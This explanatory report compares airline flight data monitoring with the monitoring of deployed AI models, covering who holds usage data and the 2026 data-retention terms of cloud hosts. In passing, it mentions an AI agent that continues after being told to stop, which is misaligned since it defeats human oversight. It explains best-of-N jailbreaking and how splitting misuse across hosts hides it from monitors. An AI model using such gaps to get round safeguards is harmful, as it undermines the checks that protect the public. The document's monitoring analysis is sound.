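# Who can monitor AI models that run as open weights, on devices or inside other companies' products

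## Flight data monitoring and the parties in an AI deployment

Monitoring an AI model after its release means collecting records of how people use it and what happens as a result, then studying them for signs of trouble. The records of use, or usage data, include the prompts people send, the outputs they receive, the times, the accounts and the model version used. Who has these records depends largely on where the model runs. The organisation that trained the model, its developer, may run it on its own servers, where it receives every request. It may also let a cloud company run the model, let a phone maker build it into a handset, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. In most of these cases, other companies stand between the developer and the model's users.

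Commercial aviation has an established routine for learning from everyday flights. It is a good comparison because in aviation it is fairly clear who holds the data and who has to act on it.

### How an airline monitors its own flights

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) defines flight data monitoring as "the proactive and non-punitive use of digital flight data from routine operations" to improve safety. The airline studies ordinary flights instead of waiting for an accident. European rules require a monitoring programme for commercial aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes the same threshold in *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes*, which puts the duty on the operator, meaning the airline. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration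 (FAA) runs a voluntary version, which it described in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004).

Airliners carry a crash-protected flight data recorder for accident investigators. For routine monitoring, many airlines add a quick access recorder, which has no crash protection but stores data for longer and makes it easier to retrieve. It logs parameters, which are measurable quantities such as airspeed, pitch angle or flap setting. The FAA noted in 2004 that some quick access recorders could handle more than 2,000 parameters and sampled them much more often than the crash-protected recorder does.

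Next the airline has to get the data off the aircraft. In the FAA's account, maintenance staff swapped the storage medium during scheduled checks, every 3 to 20 days. Newer systems send the recording over a secure wireless link when the aircraft is near the gate.

Software on the ground then converts the recording into usable units and compares it with limits that the airline has set. The FAA's examples include a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach and a bank of more than 45 degrees, with a second, more serious level at 60. The industry term for crossing a limit is "exceedance". According to the CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, most triggers combine several conditions, such as the phase of flight and the aircraft's configuration, and they can differ from airport to airport. The software also keeps selected measurements from flights without an exceedance, so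 that the airline can see a drift before it becomes an exceedance.

An analyst, or a team at a large airline, checks whether each flagged event was real. A false alert can come from a faulty sensor or from a legitimate manoeuvre, such as a sidestep to a parallel runway, which makes the aircraft appear to stray from the first runway's radio beam. If the analysts need the crew's account, they go through a gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' association, who is the only person able to link the event to names. The CAA treats this protection as a precondition of the programme, since pilots who feared punishment would stop cooperating.

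The last step is corrective action. In the CAA's worked example, a new procedure produces rates of descent almost high enough to set off the ground proximity warning. The analysts find the trend, and the airline rewrites its standard procedure. The airline then keeps measuring to confirm that the risk has fallen and that the change has not made something else worse at the same aerodrome.

### Why the routine works

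Four conditions hold inside an airline, and they are easy to overlook because aviation people take them for granted.

The airline controls the recorder. It chooses the equipment, decides what to record beyond the legal minimum and arranges the collection. It can hire a contractor to run the programme, but Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) says in *Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations* (2025) that the airline remains accountable. Because the airline has this control, the demands placed on it can be quite detailed. Under the new European standard, an airline should notice within 22 days or 10 flights that an aircraft has stopped delivering data, and repair the fault within 120 days of finding it.

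Flight data parameters are standard. A descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute is the same quantity on every flight, so a computer can check millions of values against one limit and add up the results. The data formats are less standard, and CASA warns that an airline with a mixed fleet may pay a great deal to read them all.

Every flight counts, including the uneventful ones. This gives the airline its exposure, the amount of use against which it counts incidents. The arithmetic is simple:

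rate = number of events ÷ exposure

Suppose an airline finds 6 hard landings in January and 12 in July. If it flew 3,000 flights in January and 6,000 in July, the rate was 2 per thousand flights in both months. Without the flight counts, the risk would appear to have doubled. A list of incidents cannot provide those counts, because it includes only the flights on which something went wrong.

Airlines do not recover data from every flight. For offshore helicopters, EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025) sets a minimum of valid data from 80% of a year's flights for operators with 20 or more aircraft, and 60% for smaller operators. EASA modelled these non-binding standards on the conditions for aeroplanes, and under its *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) they apply only from 1 January 2028. But an airline that recovers data from 80% of its flights still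 knows how many it flew, so it knows the size of the gap and can investigate whether the flights with missing data differ from the rest.

Finally, the company that finds the problem can usually fix it. In the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the safety manager identifies an issue and passes it to the manager responsible for the process concerned, who should act within a reasonable time. Both work for the same airline. Only an airport, air traffic control or the manufacturer can make some fixes, and in those cases the airline can only pass on what it has found. But the airline can change its own training and operating procedures without data from other airlines, though some airlines also pool theirs.

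### The manufacturer's position

An aircraft's manufacturer has no automatic role in flight data monitoring. In October 2024 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, agreed principles on aircraft data with Airbus, Embraer and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, though its announcement does not name Boeing (IATA, 2024). Under IATA's *Statement of Principles and Best Practices Regarding Aircraft Operational Data (AOD)*, anyone who wants to extract operational data from an aircraft needs the operator's prior written consent, and the operator controls the transfer of that data to others. This applies even to data that a manufacturer has labelled sensitive, according to the questions and answers on IATA's page *Aircraft Operational Data*.

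The airline controls the data, but under the same principles operators have a responsibility to share data with manufacturers to improve safety. They can choose whether to share it to improve reliability. The principles cover the data an aircraft generates, not analysis derived from it, so a manufacturer cannot use them to claim an airline's list of exceedances.

These are agreed principles, not law, and contracts can modify them. The association Airlines for Europe (A4E) complains that manufacturers receive some data that operators cannot get, and that airlines must in effect use the manufacturer's hardware and software for full access. So the operator normally holds the data, with some exceptions that favour the manufacturer.

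In AI, the developer corresponds to Airbus, and the deployer often corresponds to the airline. A deployer is an organisation that uses a finished AI product in its own work, such as a hospital that drafts patient letters with one. The developer may not know that the hospital exists. The hospital decides which staff use the tool and for what, is likely to be the first to hear when a letter is wrong, and can change its procedures the same day.

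The comparison fails in one important respect, which is who holds the data. An aircraft's recorder travels with the aircraft, so the operator has the data from the start. When a hospital uses a model over the internet, its request goes to computers that may belong to a company with which the hospital has no contract. A deployer can therefore hold less data than an airline does, while a developer that also runs the servers can hold much more than Airbus does.

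### Five roles and four routes

It takes five roles to describe who stands where:

- The developer trains the model.
- The host runs the model on its servers and answers requests to it.
- The application builder makes a product on top of a model that it did not train.
- The deployer puts the product to use in its own work.
- The user types the question or sets the task.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop stress in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). They count OpenAI as the host of its own models even where it rents servers from a cloud provider. Renting hardware does not by itself change who the host is.

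A model reaches its users by one of four routes, and the route largely determines how the first three roles combine. The example for devices is Google's Gemini Nano, a model small enough to run on a phone. The examples for the other three routes come from Stein and colleagues.

| Route | Example | Developer | Host | Who makes the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | ChatGPT | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
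| Another company's cloud or product | Mistral Large on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Mistral | Microsoft | Companies that build on Azure |
| A device | Gemini Nano on a Samsung phone | Google | None: the phone does the computing | Google, Samsung or an app maker |
| Downloaded weights | Llama 2 on a firm's own machines | Meta | The firm | The firm |

ChatGPT is the simple case because OpenAI trained the model, runs it and makes the product. The usage data therefore come from within one company, much as flight data come from within one airline. If an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, the employer becomes the deployer and knows what the answers were for, which OpenAI can only infer from the text.

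Mistral trained Mistral Large, but Microsoft runs the model and offers it to application builders through an API. A builder receives its users' data, and Microsoft, as host, processes the same data. The service can work without Mistral receiving any of it. A developer's model can also reach users through another company's product. Duolingo Max, a language-learning application, gave its users access to OpenAI's GPT-4, but those users dealt with Duolingo.

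When a model runs on a phone, there may be no host. The prompt and the answer can stay on the user's own phone, and a company receives a record only if the software sends one.

A firm that downloads Llama 2 and runs it on its own machines can be host, builder, deployer and user at once. Of the parties in the table, it is the most like an airline, because it holds its own data and can act on them. Meta does not receive those data. Many firms instead run open weights on a cloud provider's service, where a host still processes the requests. But where private individuals and small companies run the model on their own hardware, Stein and colleagues expect the hosts to be so many and so small that collecting data at scale would be difficult.

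### What a monitor would need to know

Stein and colleagues, who want governments to gather and link such data, divide it into three kinds.

Integration information describes which applications build on a model, in which industries and countries, and in what volume. Hosts usually have this information. For example, a host can count requests by region or by the customer's line of business.

Usage information describes what people do with an application, such as whether a request concerns screening job applicants or a medical question, and how far the application lets the model operate tools like a web browser. It usually comes from application builders. The same text passes through the host, but builders and users often expect the host to keep it private, so a host may process it only in anonymised form.

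Incident and impact information covers harmful events, near misses and wider effects on society, such as changes in employment. Some of it comes from incident reports, but the rest has to come from surveys of the people affected or from economic statistics. No company in the chain produces these surveys or statistics as part of its normal business.

None of the three kinds of information is much use alone. Stein and colleagues give the example of CV screening. If a few AI systems screen CVs for many employers, a bias in one system could lead all the employers using it to reject the same applicants. An employer that audits its own hiring would see, at most, its own share of the harm. To see the whole pattern, someone has to know both that the other employers use the same system, which is integration information, and how the applicants fared.

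An airline holds all such records itself and combines them. In CASA's example of a heavy landing, the crew's report gives the context, the flagged exceedance shows in numbers how hard the landing was, and the engineers' report describes the effect on the aircraft. The airline also knows how many landings it made that month.

In an AI deployment, different companies tend to hold the incident reports and the usage counts. Suppose three hospitals complain to an application builder about wrong doses in patient letters. The builder may know how many letters its product wrote. The host knows how many requests it answered, but perhaps not that they were letters. If the builder passes the complaints to the developer without the number of letters, the developer cannot tell whether the error is rare or common.

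The unit of exposure is also a problem. Everyone counts flights in the same way, but what counts as a request to a model depends on the software. A simple question may take one request, while an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, may make hundreds for a single job. If a builder splits the same work into twice as many requests, the number of incidents per request halves even though safety has not improved. Tasks completed would be a better measure for most purposes, but the deployer is the party that can say what a task was and whether the model finished it. When weights run on private machines, there may be no count of requests or tasks outside those machines.

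## What each company sees when an application calls a hosted model

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and which medicines to take afterwards. The software firm that sells the tool has no model of its own, so it calls Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained, through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models from several developers. One summary tells a patient to take methotrexate, an arthritis drug, every day, although the doctor prescribed it once a week.

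The hospital and the firm are made up, but the cloud terms are real, and they largely determine who could find out what went wrong.

### The path of one request

The doctor opens the patient's record and asks for a draft. The firm's software gathers the ward notes and medication list, then adds the firm's own instructions, such as which headings to use. Together these make up the prompt, which the doctor probably never sees in full. The firm may keep a copy of the prompt, but there is no common default because each firm agrees its own terms with its customers.

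The software sends the prompt to Bedrock through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. The firm can choose to log these calls in its own storage. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that records the time, the caller's identity, a request number, the model's identifier, and the full prompt and output. The sample entry identifies a Claude model down to a dated version. Logging is off by default, and it misses calls that reach Bedrock through some of its newer addresses.

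AWS then runs the model. Model developers have no access to the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps no prompts or outputs, whatever setting the customer chooses. Anthropic therefore receives neither the notes nor the summary. AWS still knows which model the firm called and how much text it processed, because it needs this information to bill the firm.

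The output returns to the firm's software, which shows it to the doctor as a draft to edit and sign. The signed summary goes into the patient's record. If a doctor changes a dose before signing, that edit is evidence of an error, but it can be seen later only if the tool saves both the draft and the signed version.

The same model bought elsewhere can have a different host. In Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for building on AI models, customers pay for Claude through their Microsoft account, but Anthropic operates the service, even when it runs on Microsoft's Azure hardware. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, the Azure version keeps retained text on Azure, including text that Anthropic's safety systems have flagged for its review, but sends safety scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data to Anthropic's own systems. So if the firm had bought Claude through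 Foundry, Anthropic would at least know how many requests it sent. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that Google Cloud offers one version of Claude managed by Google and another managed by Anthropic. A hospital is unlikely to know which of these arrangements its supplier has chosen.

### What hosts keep by default

Hosts store prompts and outputs mainly to support features that need earlier data, such as resuming a conversation the next day, and to speed up later answers. OpenAI calls the data those features need "application state" and, for certain features, keeps it until the customer deletes it. Google's Gemini models cache customer data for up to 24 hours to respond faster, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

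The other reason is to catch abuse, and the five large services differ a good deal in how they do this. OpenAI logs almost everything business customers send through its API and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, programs that score text for signs of forbidden use.

Anthropic's pages are not entirely consistent about how long it keeps API data. *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as it stood in June 2026, says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. By December, its developer documentation said it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The policy may have changed, or 30 days may be an outer limit. Either way, Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

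The cloud companies are more selective with most models. When Microsoft's software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. AI models review the sample first, without storing the text, and people review it if necessary. For its own Gemini models, Google Cloud logs prompts if its classifiers detect something suspicious, but it exempts customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of accepting the standard online terms. AWS's rules vary by model. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that for OpenAI's models, apart from four with open weights, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag.

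| Service | What the host keeps by default to detect abuse | For how long | Who may review it | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Nearly all prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | Needs OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Flagged content; other content for at most 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged | Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Amazon Bedrock | Nothing for Claude Opus 4.8; flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models | Up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff for a few models | The customer can set it, if the model permits |
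| Microsoft Foundry, models hosted by Microsoft | A sample, after signs of abuse | No period stated | Microsoft staff | Modified abuse monitoring, with approval |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Prompts behind suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | Google Cloud staff | The customer must avoid or switch off several features |

These are the ordinary terms. For the most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, some retention is usually a condition of access.

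The route an application uses to call a model can affect who sees its data more than the choice of model does. When a firm calls a GPT model directly, OpenAI keeps the text for up to 30 days. If the firm calls one through Foundry, Microsoft promises that OpenAI will not receive the prompts or the answers. Through Bedrock, AWS holds the flagged traffic and does not share it. On Google Cloud, Google logs every prompt and response for the newer GPT families for up to 30 days, and automated tools from both Google and the model's developer analyse the log. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for its other partner models and Google's open models.

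A host that offers zero data retention still has to process each prompt to answer it, can run automated checks as it does so, and may keep some data. OpenAI still keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the text they checked. Microsoft's version, called modified abuse monitoring, ends storage and human review but not automated review. Google Cloud customers who want zero data retention also have to turn off caching and give up some features, because Google keeps query logs for up to three days when answers draw on Google Search, and prompts and outputs for 30 days when answers use Google Maps.

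OpenAI separately collects what it calls system data, such as account details, billing information and usage statistics that contain no customer content. A host that no longer has the content can therefore still count requests, but it cannot find the errors among them.

OpenAI customers with zero retention are responsible for making sure that their own users follow OpenAI's rules. In practice, the application builder then has to do much of the monitoring, and it may be a small firm with no team for this.

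### What automated monitoring looks for

None of this monitoring is likely to catch the wrong dose. Google examines the prompts it logs for Gemini only to check whether a customer has broken its policies. Microsoft's system looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct. A summary that tells a patient to take methotrexate every day breaks no rule of this kind, so a misuse classifier would treat it as ordinary medical text.

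A program that compared the summary with the ward notes might find the mistake. But that would check the tool's quality, and the firm or the hospital is better placed to do it because they know what a correct summary looks like.

Hosted monitoring is better suited to catching people who misuse a model on purpose. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists patterns that become visible only across several interactions: users who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate between accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. It also describes a risk that doesn't require a malicious user, an AI agent that continues after someone has told it to stop. In any of these cases, a single request might look normal. A host with 30 days of logs can check earlier requests, but until recently OpenAI's safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction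 alone.

OpenAI's answer is a system named Private Safety Processing. In the zero-retention version it works like this:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs stay in encrypted storage that the customer controls.
2. OpenAI's automated systems search related interactions for patterns of misuse.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives an alert with its category and severity but none of the text.
4. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and may choose to share the text with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

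OpenAI was testing this with early customers in August 2026, and its API documentation listed it as an option by November. The design is promising because it separates detecting a problem from reading the content. But unless the customer cooperates, OpenAI's staff have to judge a case from only a category and a severity, which is a problem when the customer is the suspect. And if someone splits a harmful project between OpenAI, Bedrock and Google Cloud, each host sees only part of the pattern.

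### Who could explain the wrong dose

At the hospital, the doctor misses the mistake and signs. Two days later a pharmacist notices it, corrects the record and calls the patient, who has already taken extra tablets. The following week a different hospital admits the patient with symptoms of an overdose.

Five pieces of information would help explain the dosing error. The prompt shows whether the ward notes already contained the error. The output shows what the model wrote before anyone edited it. The model version shows whether an update came shortly before the error and which other products might share the fault. The pharmacist's correction establishes that the dose was wrong, and the patient's outcome shows how much harm the error did.

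| | Hospital | Software firm | AWS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only the notes that went into it | Yes, if it keeps logs | Not after answering | No |
| Output | Yes, in the patient's record | Yes, if it keeps logs | Not after answering | No |
| Model version | Only if the firm discloses it | Yes | Yes | Not for this request |
| Clinician's correction | Yes | Only if the hospital reports it | No | No |
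| Patient's outcome | Only if the other hospital reports it | No | No | No |

No party has all five. The hospital knows that something went wrong but cannot tell whether the model, the firm's instructions or its own notes caused it. The firm could find out if it had switched on its log, but it has no reason to look until the hospital complains. Anthropic, the only company in the chain that can retrain the model, learns of the event only if someone reports it.

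Under a direct contract with OpenAI, the developer would also be the host and by default would have the prompt and the output for up to 30 days, temporarily filling in the upper-right corner of this table. If the second hospital took six weeks to trace the overdose to the summary, the text would normally have been deleted. Even within the 30 days, OpenAI would need a request number or an exact time to find the summary.

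The hospital could narrow this gap by building the tool itself on Bedrock and turning on the log. It would then have the prompt, the output, the version and the correction, and of the five it would lack only the other hospital's report. Its position would be much like that of an airline with its own flight data. But it still could not see what happens at other hospitals that use the same model, and a single wrong dose is weak evidence about the model. The firm may serve fifty hospitals and could see whether methotrexate doses go wrong in all of them, if they pass their corrections back.

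### What practitioners told NIST

The best recent survey of these problems is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a literature review. About 200 outside experts from companies and universities attended the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions from participants. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers.

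One theme was an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Participants asked what companies should report up and down the chain, and when. They did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Some complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on what reaches the news, which would leave out a wrong dose that a pharmacist quietly corrects. According to the literature, no central body receives reports, and each incident database has its own inclusion criteria.

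Limited visibility was another theme. A paper in the review found that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Customers also see little. One participant said of other companies' applications, "we just don't have visibility into what they will do with our data". Employers also lose track when staff put work questions to an AI service through a personal account. If a doctor in the hospital pasted notes into a private chatbot account, the notes would not pass through the firm or appear in its log, and the table above would not apply.

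Rao and colleagues set out to collect problems and did not measure how common they are. The quotations are anonymous and come from notes, so a reader cannot tell whether a developer or a bank was speaking. But the workshops drew people from every part of the supply chain, including suppliers of computing power, model developers, application builders and deployers. These participants asked how information should pass between them, which suggests that they had no settled way of sharing it.

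The account of downstream use in NIST's review relies on the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose about their models. The 2025 edition appeared too late for the review. Bommasani and colleagues, who compiled the index, concluded that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or gets the information from its customers, and then shares it. This describes Claude on Bedrock well, but it is less accurate where the developer is also the host. OpenAI can learn a good deal about use from 30 days of logs, even if it cannot see what happened to the patient.

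### The case for keeping prompts confidential

It would be easy to conclude that hosts should simply keep more and pass it on. There are good reasons why they do not.

The discharge summary contains a diagnosis, a list of drugs and probably a name. The patient shared this information with a doctor who has a duty of confidentiality, and may not know that a software firm and a cloud company are involved, let alone a developer. A law firm that asks a model about a client's case has a similar duty, and a drug company that asks about an unpublished compound could lose a trade secret. Once a company deletes its copy of the data, that copy cannot leak or be handed over under a court order. OpenAI gives health data, financial records and proprietary research as examples of what its customers need to protect, and acknowledges that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations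 or with their promises to the people they serve.

InfoQ (2026) quoted a Reddit user who works with Dutch financial companies and who said that a client, a large bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry because of how the service handles data. Anthropic processes the prompts sent to Claude through Foundry, and customers cannot restrict that processing to Europe. This is one anonymous anecdote, but it shows how a developer can lose a customer because it has access to the customer's data.

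In a paper that NIST reviewed, Chan and colleagues point out that times and details in an incident report can identify a person even if the report names nobody. Only a few patients will have left a particular hospital on a particular Tuesday with a new prescription for methotrexate. Blurring the details protects the patient but makes the report less useful to an engineer.

Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, note that a company's activity logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and that its privacy promises to business customers may also prevent it from sharing them.

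But confidentiality does not always require deletion. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer contracts under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, that let hospitals send them patient data. Anthropic describes its version as a set of safeguards, including encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells customers who handle health information that they do not also need zero data retention. OpenAI likewise allows health data in some arrangements where it retains the content. So a US hospital could lawfully use a host that keeps its prompts for a time. Whether the host may then use those prompts to study wrong doses depends on the contract.

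## Contract terms for sharing usage data with the developer

Until June 2026, a company that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock could be sure that Anthropic would never receive its prompts. Anthropic then released a more capable generation of models and required that prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days, even when customers used the models on other companies' clouds. Banks, law firms and healthcare providers objected. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced systems that search a customer's records for misuse without the developer's staff reading them. The Bedrock terms have also changed since June.

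### Why developers want records of many exchanges

As OpenAI's list of patterns showed, some misuse becomes visible only across several exchanges, each made up of one prompt and the model's answer. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Network engineers ask both kinds of question every day, so neither conversation alone is a good reason to act, though the two together might be.

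Repetition causes a similar problem. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards stop 99% of such attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

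If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1% for a single attempt, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. Real variations on a prompt resemble each other, so the true figures would differ. But a safeguard that looks strong on any one attempt can still fail against someone who keeps trying, and 300 nearly identical prompts are easy to spot in a log.

Stolen credentials are harder to catch because a thief with a customer's access key sends requests in that customer's name, and each request may look ordinary. The monitor has to spot a departure from the customer's normal traffic, so it needs some record of what that traffic looks like. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for storing data.

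Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can detect behaviour over time only if it keeps some information between exchanges. It could store just a risk score for each exchange and discard the text. But a score reflects only what the classifier was set to detect that day. If the developer learns of a new misuse technique two weeks later, it can search old text for it but can do little with old scores. However, the text is also the data customers least want anyone else to hold.

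### Anthropic's rule for Covered Models

Anthropic applies the retention rule to Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as Claude models whose capabilities substantially exceed those of earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic decides which models qualify. It designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, their 5.1 successors on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Mythos models are available only to approved partners, while Fable models are generally available. Fable 5 and 5.1 share an underlying model with their Mythos counterparts but have extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology.

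Under the rule, prompts and outputs are stored for at least 30 days and then automatically deleted, unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them. The rule applies wherever the model runs, so it covers a bank's use of Fable 5 even if the bank buys the service from AWS. Anthropic could impose this condition because AWS cannot offer the model without Anthropic's agreement.

Nothing changed for most users, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans. Anthropic explains that the rule affected organisations with zero data retention, under which the host stores no prompts or outputs after answering. These organisations could keep that arrangement for older models and turn retention on only where they wanted the new ones. On Anthropic's own platform, they did this by changing the setting for one workspace. In Microsoft Foundry, the setting covers a whole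 Azure subscription, so they had to open a separate subscription.

Automated systems search the stored text for signs of harm. By default no Anthropic employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example when those systems have flagged it. Each access is logged, and the reviewers cannot alter the log. Anthropic can keep flagged text beyond the 30 days, up to its general limit of two years.

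### The provider_data_share setting on Bedrock

When Fable 5 came to Bedrock, customers had to set their data retention mode to `provider_data_share` before they could use it. This mode allowed AWS to retain their data and share it with the model's developer. The web console had no option for this, so an administrator had to make the change through the API. There was no alternative mode, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026).

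The process in June worked like this:

1. The customer's administrator set the mode for an account in one AWS region, or for a single project.
2. An application sent a prompt, and Bedrock checked that the mode met the model's requirement. If it did not, Bedrock refused the request.
3. Bedrock ran the model and returned the answer.
4. The prompt and the output went to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them.

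AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", which the analyst firm Securosis quoted when it criticized the launch. Many companies had chosen Bedrock because it stood between them and the developers. Securosis concluded that Bedrock had lost this neutrality and was now a "passthrough".

According to AWS, the customer's mode on Bedrock only gives permission, and each model's own requirement determines what AWS stores. Choosing `provider_data_share` for Fable 5 therefore did not expose everything a customer did on Bedrock, and the terms for Claude Opus 4.8 stayed the same. A company could also block the mode throughout its organisation, but its programmers then could not use Fable 5.

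AWS has since replaced this arrangement with the `aws_review` mode. `provider_data_share` still exists, but AWS labels it "legacy" and no longer shares any content under it.

| | Bedrock in June 2026 | Bedrock in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode required for Fable models | `provider_data_share` | `aws_review`, or the old mode |
| Where prompts and outputs go | To Anthropic | They stay inside AWS |
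| Who may review them | Anthropic | AWS |
| How long they are kept | 30 days | Up to 30 days |

Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but AWS staff now carry it out. AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how much they may read. Its data retention page allows review of any request to a Fable model, while its abuse detection page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged. Customers with strict confidentiality duties would be safer assuming that staff may read any request.

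The date of the change is uncertain. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded on 2 September that AWS had removed a reference to an agreement covering data transfers to Anthropic. Anthropic had announced its new safeguards the day before, so the removal is probably connected to that announcement. AWS does not say how much text, if any, it sent to Anthropic during the summer.

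The terms are lighter for OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, where AWS keeps only flagged traffic. In Houze's example, suppose the classifier passes the question about the software weakness but flags the later one about remote access. AWS would have only the second conversation if the model were OpenAI's, but with Fable it would have both, along with a month of text from many customers who had done nothing wrong.

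Because of Anthropic's rule, AWS now keeps records on Bedrock that Anthropic cannot read. If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email customers to ask how they use the service and may suspend those who do not respond. AWS has not published what it tells Anthropic in such cases.

### The dispute over mandatory retention

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts why and for how long a company may keep personal data, but it does not forbid 30 days of storage as such. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore too sweeping when it says that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the new models because storing proprietary data breached privacy frameworks and the GDPR.

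The objections Anthropic reports hearing are more practical and more convincing. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another vendor hold its data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, also comes with rules about who may see it. For customers with such material, an outside reviewer was a problem even if the storage was secure.

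The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles that it keeps private, declined for a different reason to run its verified tests of Fable 5. Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The storage rule was meant to make the model safer, but it also kept the public from getting an independent measurement of it. The article illustrates the legal risk with the *New York Times* copyright case, in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected, because it had never kept their data.

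In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, and it later denied that it wanted the data for training. A company that risks losing business over a rule probably believes in its reasons, but outsiders cannot judge from this how well retention works. When Anthropic announced the replacement in September, it cited "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but did not say how many attacks it had caught using stored records after immediate checks had missed them.

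OpenAI agreed that it needed context from several exchanges but argued that it could get this without holding the customer's text. According to Gogia in CBINEWS, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the developer to receive only an alert. Within two weeks of OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had announced a design that also left the evidence with the customer.

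### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began to roll out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Convective, a consultancy, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. Its summary explains how records enter the customer's encrypted storage, where OpenAI's automated systems can search them:

1. A safety classifier checks an exchange. The system selects the exchange for storage if the classifier refers it, or if a sampling rule picks it.
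2. The system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The customer must make sure that nothing deletes them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the record.

"Zero data retention" therefore describes what OpenAI keeps, while the customer holds a 30-day record that its own security and deletion policies have to cover.

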